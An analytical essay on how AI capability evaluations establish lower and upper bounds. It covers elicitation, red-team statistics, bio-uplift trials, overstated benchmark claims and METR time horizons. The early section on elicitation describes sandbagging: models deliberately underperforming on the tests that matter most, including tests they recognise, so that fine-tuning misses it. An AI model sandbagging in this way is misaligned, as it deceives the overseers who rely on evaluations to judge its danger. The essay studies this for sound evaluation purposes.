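Headcount can also mislead. If the 100 contractors have three weeks before a release, they put in 300 person-weeks. Six attackers working full-time for a year put in slightly more, and they can use any methods published in the meantime.

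### What prompting and fine-tuning take for granted

A model that performs below its ability will get a low score even when a skilled red team tests it. The two most common elicitation methods are prompting a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with any request, and fine-tuning the model on tasks similar to those in the test. Clymer sets out what a developer has to argue before trusting these methods.

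| Method | What the developer has to show | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a helpful-only model | The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform | The model has a habit that nobody thought of |
| | Helpful-only training removes most of them | Training corrects only the habits that appear during training |
| | The remaining ones are unlikely | The model deliberately does badly on a few important tests |
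| Fine-tuning on similar tasks | A model that underperforms on the test also underperforms on the training tasks | The training tasks are few, or differ from the test |
| | The training signal penalises underperformance | The human examples or grades are worse than the model's best work |
| | Training then removes the underperformance | There are too few examples, or the model never tries the better strategy |

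Helpful-only training probably removes a model's reluctance to help with harmful requests, since a developer can include some of those requests in the training. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to remove because a model could do it only on the tests that matter most. Fine-tuning may miss it too. If a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and the model sandbags on only one of the other five, the training never corrects it.

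Human examples can also teach a model the wrong way to work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants, so an agent trained to imitate people might do worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't have that problem, but a model could deliberately avoid good strategies so that training never rewards them. Clymer thinks developers could often deal with this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it.

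In 2025 Clymer didn't think models could sandbag on selected tests, in which case prompting a helpful-only model would have been enough. That judgement is now dated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats sandbagging as a real problem, citing evidence that models can underperform on tests they recognise. Clymer also suggests checking whether scores depart from the trend across earlier models, or whether a model fails easy questions while passing hard ones. These checks work better for familiar skills, where testers know what pattern to expect.

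Experiments with password-locked models can check whether fine-tuning removes underperformance, but only up to a level of skill that the experimenters have already seen.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect if the developer leaves room for error. Suppose a developer plans to restrict a model once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its red team reaches 25%. With earlier models, outsiders eventually beat the red team's score by up to 10 points. Adding those 10 points gives 35%, which is still 15 points below the threshold.

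A margin of this kind works only if future improvements resemble past ones. Nobody who based a margin on ordinary improvements would have allowed for Naptime's gain of 66 points. If the developer in the example added 66 points instead of 10, the model would be far over the threshold, and so would almost any other model.

Repeated testing makes a smaller margin defensible, because the margin has to cover only the improvements that arrive before the next test. Clymer concedes that no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and training methods. But the red team can use those methods too, so the developer can repeat the evaluation as new ones appear. Retesting helps only if the developer can still restrict the model when its score rises, which the developer can't do after publishing the weights.

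Some developers build a safety margin into their choice of task. They test for an easier "precursor" skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a model fails that test, they treat the failure as a sign that the next, somewhat larger model will also be safe. Barnett and Thiergart find this idea in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They argue that the dangerous skill could appear too soon after the precursor for the testing schedule to catch the gap, or at the same time if one underlying change produces both. A better elicitation method could also improve both skills at once in a model that had already passed its safety test.

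### How rare a success can a clean test rule out?

Kaur's paper, a single-author preprint from a security company's research lab, examines when a test with no harmful answers is good evidence of safety. A harmful answer depends on a model's willingness as well as its skill, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare success. This table gives the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers produces none in a test.

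| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A clean result on either would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably produce a clean result too.

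Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the harm rate is p or that it is half of p. After n prompts with no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, Λ is about 0.07, so a prior probability of 50% for the higher rate should fall to about 7%. With p at 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

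Halving the odds takes about 1.4/p prompts. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds once p is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence. Nobody has measured whether the most dangerous harms are that rare.

The exact cut-off depends on the budget and on the choice to count a halving of the odds as informative. A developer with short prompts and an automatic grader could run more than 100,000 attempts. That many would be unaffordable for long agent tasks, since at FrontierMath Erdős's limit of $300 per run they would cost $30 million.

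Real benchmarks are also weaker than their size suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on one another. If n prompts come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, the test contains roughly as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent prompts. For 520 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 153, which raises the upper limit after a clean result from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%.

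The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were at least three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Most of the queries were ordinary, though, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. No large public collection of attacks exists for comparison.

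Improving a search is often more efficient than extending it. Suppose a red team's full campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the calculation.

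An elicitation campaign counts as one attempt, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt in light of the last answer, so the prompts aren't independent. To repeat the trial, someone else has to start again from the beginning.

This suggests a way to check Clymer's comparison of labour and skill. The developer can give the red team a positive control, a model that certainly has the dangerous skill, and record how often the team finds that skill. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The rate would still overstate the team's chance of finding the skill in the model under test if that model hides it and the control doesn't.

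### A trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but a safety decision may depend on how much the model helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment measuring this in a working laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

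After 39 four-hour sessions, four people in the group with models (5.2%) had completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. With only nine successes, the trial couldn't distinguish between these possibilities and therefore doesn't prove that models don't help. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

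Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after they had seen the data. It estimates that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides an upper bound, because an effect larger than 2.6 times is unlikely, but the bound is loose. A government worried about biological weapons would hardly ignore a 2.6-fold increase in the number of novices who succeed.

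Some of the detailed results favour the models. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The bound also depends on how well the participants used the models. They had four hours of training, and they struggled to get correct DNA sequences for one of the core tasks. More practised users might have got more help, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the trial.

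Other studies have mostly been smaller. The table gives examples from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where "uplift" means the improvement from access to a model.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Model and web, or web alone | No significant uplift |
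| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial with three groups | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people |
| Computer-based study, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy with models |

A study with eight or ten people could detect only an enormous effect, so a finding of "no evidence of uplift" is almost no evidence that uplift is absent. The one large effect in the table comes from tasks on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The two 2026 studies used different tasks and measures, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.42 gives only a rough idea of the size of that gap.

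### When models pass the tests

Developers can avoid many of these difficulties while models still fail easy tests. A model that can't complete a one-hour programming task almost certainly can't do a month of research alone, because a model capable of the research would pass the easier test. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the ones they still fail may be harder than the dangerous tasks developers want to rule out. For example, a model that can't solve an open problem posed by Erdős may still be able to help someone break into a power company's network.

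In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's time-horizon tasks. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% upper limit of about 60 hours. With so few failures, METR couldn't tell whether the model could handle a day and a half of work or more than a week of it.

Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. One threshold for ASL-4, a level in its safety policy, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Test results had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model had crossed the threshold, and they said no.

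The researchers' opinions have some value, since they use the model every day and know the job. But even if the 16 were a random sample of independent judges, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree under the zero-success limit. The researchers also work for the company whose product they were assessing, and they judged the model as they had used it, which may not be the best way to use it.

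Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, predicted in early 2026 that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. Developers can build harder tests, but timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Models might also become capable of passing the new tests before developers finish building them.

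Chan considers trials with human participants, surveys of experts, and outside auditors who can see a company's internal information. Trials take months, the experts may not know enough, and the public has to trust the auditors. Better measurement can't solve the whole problem, because a model may eventually have the dangerous skill, and an accurate test would then confirm it.

### What developers' reports contain

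Outsiders need at least the number of attempts and the number of successes to check a company's claim of inability. Kaur looked for these numbers in nine public developer documents. Only one reported result gave exact figures for both harmful answers and total answers, and none of the documents gave the information needed to adjust for related prompts. Kaur describes this review as preliminary. If a developer reports no harmful answers but omits the number of prompts, which could be ten or ten thousand, readers can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers.

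Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, an old model, that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. A user who tries a prompt several times would want to know the rate per answer.

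Outside testing doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. It also cites analyses suggesting that reporting quality has declined.

The AI developer Reflection claimed more than its evidence supports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and the test covered only one virus. Reflection scored the plans against 14 features that a workable protocol should have. Citing a small sample and a significant outlier, it said it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

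A small sample with an outlier supports a weaker conclusion than that, because it leaves a wide range of effects possible, including a large one. A comparison between two models also can't by itself show that neither helps. Reflection acknowledges that the study leaves out laboratory skill and troubleshooting, and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

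## How reports with only one bound mislead

Reflection turned a small, inconclusive study into a claim that neither model helps novices. Reports can overstate a success in a similar way. A company picks its model's best result, people who repeat it leave out the conditions, and readers assume the model has the other skills a person who achieved it would have. The result may be a valid lower bound on the model's ability, but it doesn't show readers where that ability ends.

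A person who does well on a test usually has related skills too. Someone who passes a bar exam has spent years studying law, so they can probably also read a contract and spot a bad argument. A language model learns differently and can reach the same score without those skills.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the claim is unusually well documented because Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the percentile came from.

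GPT-4's reported score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, was 298 out of 400. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its percentile figure. Martínez found that the figure roughly matched a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower than first-time candidates. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July.

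GPT-4's percentile drops as the comparison group gets stronger:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | – | – |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, and his paper gives both 45 and 48 for the whole exam in the last row.

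The correction doesn't change GPT-4's score, which is 298 in every row. OpenAI didn't say which candidates it had compared the model with. It also called its percentiles "conservative", meaning at the low end of the plausible range. But a 90th percentile among February candidates isn't a lower bound on the percentile among July candidates, who are stronger as a group.

The figures for written tasks are the least certain. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with the grading of the written answers. The percentiles also depend on elicitation, since GPT-4 did better on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning than with a minimal prompt. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion. A comparison group made up mostly of people who had already failed is a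 poor stand-in for test takers in general, though people can reasonably disagree about which group would be best.

Some readers then drew conclusions about legal work from the exam result. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeated the 90th-percentile figure, quoted a description of the result as "a watershed moment", and discussed what it meant for AI tools in the legal profession. The exam is a weak guide to legal work. Martínez points out that it tests general legal principles rather than the law of any one state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 also scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an advanced secondary-school exam in English literature. A person who wrote that badly would be unlikely to finish near the top of a bar exam in which half the marks are for writing.

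### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, a claim about GPT-5 became stronger as people repeated it. According to Scientific American, a mathematician named Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about a problem on Thomas Bloom's Erdős website, and it pointed him to a paper that had already solved the problem. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

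eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces what happened next. Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

On Bloom's website, "open" only means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Nusca reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers Bloom hadn't seen. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

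*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes giving the model a link to a problem, or a screenshot of it, and telling it to search for a solution even though the website listed the problem as open. Searching for the problem's number wouldn't have helped, because the website's numbering only dates from 2024 and the papers containing solutions were older. GPT-5 had to recognise the same question in papers that might describe it in different terms. The experiment therefore gives a lower bound on GPT-5's ability to search the literature, but no evidence about whether it could have proved the results itself.

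The correction removed a piece of evidence for mathematical skill, but it didn't show that the skill was missing, since the researchers had asked the model to search. Some readers nevertheless took it as evidence against AI. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called it the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier".

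The doubts soon looked outdated. The first solution to an Erdős problem that Terence Tao accepted as an AI's own work came on 4 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. That spring, an amateur mathematician solved another problem by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). In his paper with Epoch AI, Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, later called AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems "a watershed moment". These solutions came after GPT-5's release, and those with a named model used a newer version, so they don't show that GPT-5 could have produced them.

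Even an accurate count of solved problems can mislead. Between October and early 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, but Scientific American notes that most of this help was literature search. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* also reports Tao's warning that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. A problem may have been open for fifty years without anyone seriously trying to solve it, but readers may assume that people tried and failed throughout that time.

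### A discovery with human help

A success can also depend on help that the announcement leaves out. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover an enzyme, and a group of biologists might then say that they had studied the enzyme for years and had given the model their findings.

If the biologists were right, their findings would be part of the elicitation method. The discovery would then be a lower bound on what the model can do when given years of specialist work, and wouldn't show that it would have succeeded without that work. But the biologists' account wouldn't show that the model added nothing. To separate the two contributions, someone would have to list what the group already knew and what was new in the model's answer, or give the model the same raw data without the group's findings.

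### A browser and a compiler

People can disagree about what a software project proves even when everyone can inspect the result. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, described an experiment in which hundreds of agents using GPT-5.2 worked for a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser called FastRender. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, presents this as a test of how far a developer can push a large fleet of agents.

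Critics judged the project as a browser. emsh.cat's *Cursor implied success without evidence* (2026) reported that its author could find no version in the project's history that compiled cleanly, and that the project had seemingly never been able to build. But within days Simon Willison had run the browser, so at least one version worked by then. His notes, reposted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describe a Google homepage that looked mostly right, but with a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon near the search button.

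The C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote met a similar response. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini calls the project a stress test of agent teams. Sixteen agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions. Their compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor.

Some retellings left out the conditions. The headline of Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* continues "With Zero Human Input". The agents worked without Carlini's intervention, but only after he had designed the tests, the working environment and the feedback that kept them going. *Link* (sahilds1, 2026), a short summary on a personal blog, mentions both this preparation and the limitations that Carlini couldn't fix, such as the lack of a 16-bit x86 compiler.

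The Analytics Vidhya article also stresses that the test went well beyond "Hello World", the tiny program that beginners write first. Yet Kapoor and colleagues report that users complained the compiler failed to compile "Hello World" out of the box. A person who had written a compiler that could build Linux would almost certainly have made sure it handled this program too. The fault may have been in the installation rather than the compiler's logic, but a new user would be stuck either way.

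Chris Lattner, who has built several major compilers, was more positive after reading the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, says that Lattner was generally impressed. Lattner also thought that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over implementation.

Kapoor and colleagues explain that people disagreed about the browser and the compiler because the projects' developers hadn't said clearly what they were measuring. Both projects are impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task. They are much weaker evidence that agents can deliver usable software, which also has to be reliable and easy to maintain, so they don't set a lower bound on that ability.

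A well-defined task can give agents a big advantage. In February 2026, a Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rewrite Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. According to the announcement, the rewrite covered 94% of the original and cost $1,100 in model fees. Kapoor and colleagues report that people who later analyzed the project found persistent security problems. They also doubted that the approach would work as well for other kinds of software, because it had depended on existing tests and infrastructure built by people. The agents that wrote the compiler could also check their work against existing test suites. Neither project shows what agents would do with a new product whose requirements nobody has written down.

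### Code that passes the tests

Passing the tests in an ordinary coding benchmark also doesn't guarantee that the work is usable. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix a reported problem in an open-source project, and automated tests check its solution. Kapoor and colleagues note that the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would reject many of the solutions that pass. Elsewhere in the paper they say "most" rather than "many", and they give no figure, so the share that would be rejected is unclear.

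A test checks whether a program gives the right output in particular cases. A maintainer also has to consider whether other people will understand the change, whether it will break something the tests don't cover, and who will look after it. Suppose a program crashes when a user enters an empty name. An agent could make the tests pass by handling that one case, but a maintainer might want a fix for every missing field.

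For example, if an agent passes 80% of the tasks and maintainers would accept 60% of its passing solutions, only 48% of its attempts produce code that a project could use straight away. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that every solution that fails the tests is unusable.

Even a measured acceptance rate of 48% wouldn't be an upper bound on the agent's ability to write acceptable code. The agent may not know the project's standards, and human programmers often have to revise their work after a review. A fairer test would show the agent the maintainers' comments and let it try again. If the maintainers still rejected most solutions, that would be better evidence of a limit.

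A benchmark average can also hide how reliable an agent is. Earlier work by several of the paper's authors found that agents' average accuracy was improving drastically, while measures of reliability improved much more slowly. A company that saw only the averages might expect to leave an agent unsupervised sooner than it safely could.

### From one failure to "AI cannot"

A report of a real failure can also lead readers to believe that AI is weaker than it is. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the language researcher Samuel Bowman argued that researchers who wanted to counter hype were sometimes reporting failures in misleading ways.

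People kept citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Later papers cited this result as evidence about language systems in general, even after much better systems had replaced the ones tested.

Bowman also warned about tests built from questions that a particular model had already got wrong. That model will do badly on the test by design, so its low score doesn't show how often it fails on ordinary questions. Reporting only the best result misleads in the opposite direction. He worried that understating what models can do would damage researchers' credibility and leave society less prepared for harm from more powerful systems.

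In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give a made-up example of how the error could spread. A medical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and outdated model, without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads the abstract or the newspaper report doesn't learn which model failed or under what conditions.

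### How far behind the published tests are

Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers to find out how common the elements of this error are. The papers tested language models on practical tasks, such as those in medicine, law, coding and education, and nearly all were published between January 2022 and April 2026. The figures here come from the September 2026 revision of their study.

Each model's capability score comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale so that it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A score has no meaning by itself, but the difference between two scores shows how far apart the models are. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.9, is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142.0. A single scale can hide uneven skills, so a model that specialises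 in one subject may get a low score despite being very good at it.

For each paper, the audit calculated

gap = index of the best model available at the time of the test − index of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between those two Claude models. It grew by about 4 points a year. Most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, however, so the audit had to assume a date. Its main estimate assumes 180 days before publication, and other assumptions change the result considerably:

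| Date of the test | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The first three rows use a paper's own date when it gives one. The last row needs no assumption about dates, but its papers may not be typical. For example, medical papers were far more likely than coding papers to give test dates. The audit is therefore good evidence that the typical paper tests a model below the best available, but much weaker evidence that the typical gap is as large as 10 points.

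Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 995 of the papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model seemed to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 named such a model. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap for the whole set fell to 9.01 points.

The papers' conclusions were often broader than their tests. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general. A language model classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected its results using a sample of 231 abstracts that people had checked. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23% a year.

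Readers usually couldn't find the missing conditions in the full paper either. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode and whose full text was available to the audit, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a failure would persist if that setting were changed.

Several poor settings together could hide a lot of skill. If a test uses nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, it measures

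0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

of what the model could do. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a version of the coding benchmark. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and work down through nine changes to 9.9%. This isn't a measurement of the elicitation gap for a single model. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements from the benchmark, and those three also switch to an older model. The settings can also compensate for one another, in which case multiplying their effects gives the wrong answer.

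### What an outdated test leaves open

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A study of an old model may reach a conclusion that still holds for the newest one. For example, newer models aren't reliably better at counting identical letters, so a failure there could have lasted through several generations. Finding out requires rerunning the test with a current model and better elicitation, which the audit didn't do.

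The audit also doesn't show that sceptical researchers choose weaker models. After adjustment for field and year, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones (95% interval 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger). Papers claiming that AI works therefore use outdated models about as often as papers claiming that it doesn't. If a 2026 paper reports that an old model gives good legal advice, current models may be better still, or the old model may have a weakness that only a harder test would reveal.

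The effect of these reports on people's expectations is less well documented than the reports themselves. Martínez shows that the 90th-percentile claim spread by listing news outlets and legal scholars who repeated it. He suggests that exaggerated scores may lead lawyers and their clients to rely on AI when they shouldn't, but he didn't measure whether anyone did. Gringras and Salahshoor likewise tallied what abstracts said and only inferred how doctors and policymakers would read them.

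Willison is one of a few people who have recorded their reactions. In early January 2026 he predicted that somebody would build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029. After seeing FastRender, he wrote that he may have been off by three years. On 27 January, Willison (2026) raised the forecast to a production-grade browser built by a small team. He had run FastRender himself and knew its flaws, so his reaction is little evidence of how people who saw only a headline responded.

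Researchers could measure that effect by giving one group of readers an abstract that says "AI" failed a task, and another group the same abstract with the model, date and settings filled in. They could then ask both groups how likely a current model would be to succeed, and run the task on a current model to see which group's estimates were closer.

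## Stating both bounds in one claim

A report may give the model, date and settings of a test but only one bound. If a study reports that a small model failed at diagnosis without tools, a doctor can't tell how well it would have done with them. If GPT-6 Astra disproves a famous conjecture, a mathematician can't tell from that result how often it would solve similar problems. A report can fill both gaps by stating, in one claim, the best performance anyone found and the point where performance breaks down.

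### Why one bound isn't enough

When testers search for a success and find one, they learn that the model can do the task but not how often it will. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could advertise a success from the first group or the mixed one, and the two would look the same, but customers could depend on the model only for tasks in the first group.

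A model that fails a task under one configuration may still be able to do it under another, as GPT-4 Turbo's results in the Naptime scaffold showed.

People also need different bounds for different decisions. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know what it can do reliably. Apple, preparing for a large number of AI-written apps, needs to know the best result a model can produce, however rare. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs an upper bound. People who publish test results can't know which of these decisions readers will use them for.

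There is a good argument for reporting both bounds for the same model, tasks and budget. If the best result comes from a new model with a $20,000 budget and the failure comes from an old one limited to 16,000 tokens, the two results don't show the range of either model's capabilities.

The bound based on failures will usually be a reliability limit. A report with no argument for an upper bound should state that it has none, because readers may otherwise mistake the reliability limit for an upper bound.

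A test needs both bounds only if other people will cite its result as evidence of what a model can do. A team that only wants to warn Apple about spam can stop after one success.

### Two horizons from one curve

METR's time horizons show how two figures from the same test can give very different impressions. The formula for the fitted curve, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is equivalent to

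p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the odds of success, which are 1 when t equals h.

The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's figures for that model, which are from December 2025. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. At 80% success the odds are 4, so

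(289 / 27)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

With h and β known, the formula gives the success rate at any other task length. For an 8-minute task, the odds of success are (289/8)^0.585, or about 8.2, which is a success rate of 89%. For a 16-hour task, they are (289/960)^0.585, or about 0.5, which is 33%.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 89% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
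| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of the task length cuts Opus 4.5's odds of success by a third. The model fails about one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes, so a reader who saw only the 50% horizon might overestimate its reliability on short tasks. Ranking by the 80% horizon alone would put Opus 4.5 slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached 32 minutes, and would leave out that Opus had the longest 50% horizon METR had published.

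The curve is less exact than the table suggests. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR said its suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper bound. Success also didn't fall smoothly with task length. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that Opus solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours but about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. The formula predicts 57% for a three-hour task. Most of the 2-to-4-hour tasks were about cybersecurity, so the model may have struggled with the subject more than the length.

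Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Opus 4.5's success rates at 8 and 27 minutes may therefore be closer together than 89% and 80%, and a small improvement in the model could greatly lengthen its 80% horizon.

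Extending the curve to higher reliability gives an absurd 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

These figures illustrate the method rather than what current models can do, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 has since changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by about 11%. METR's later *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

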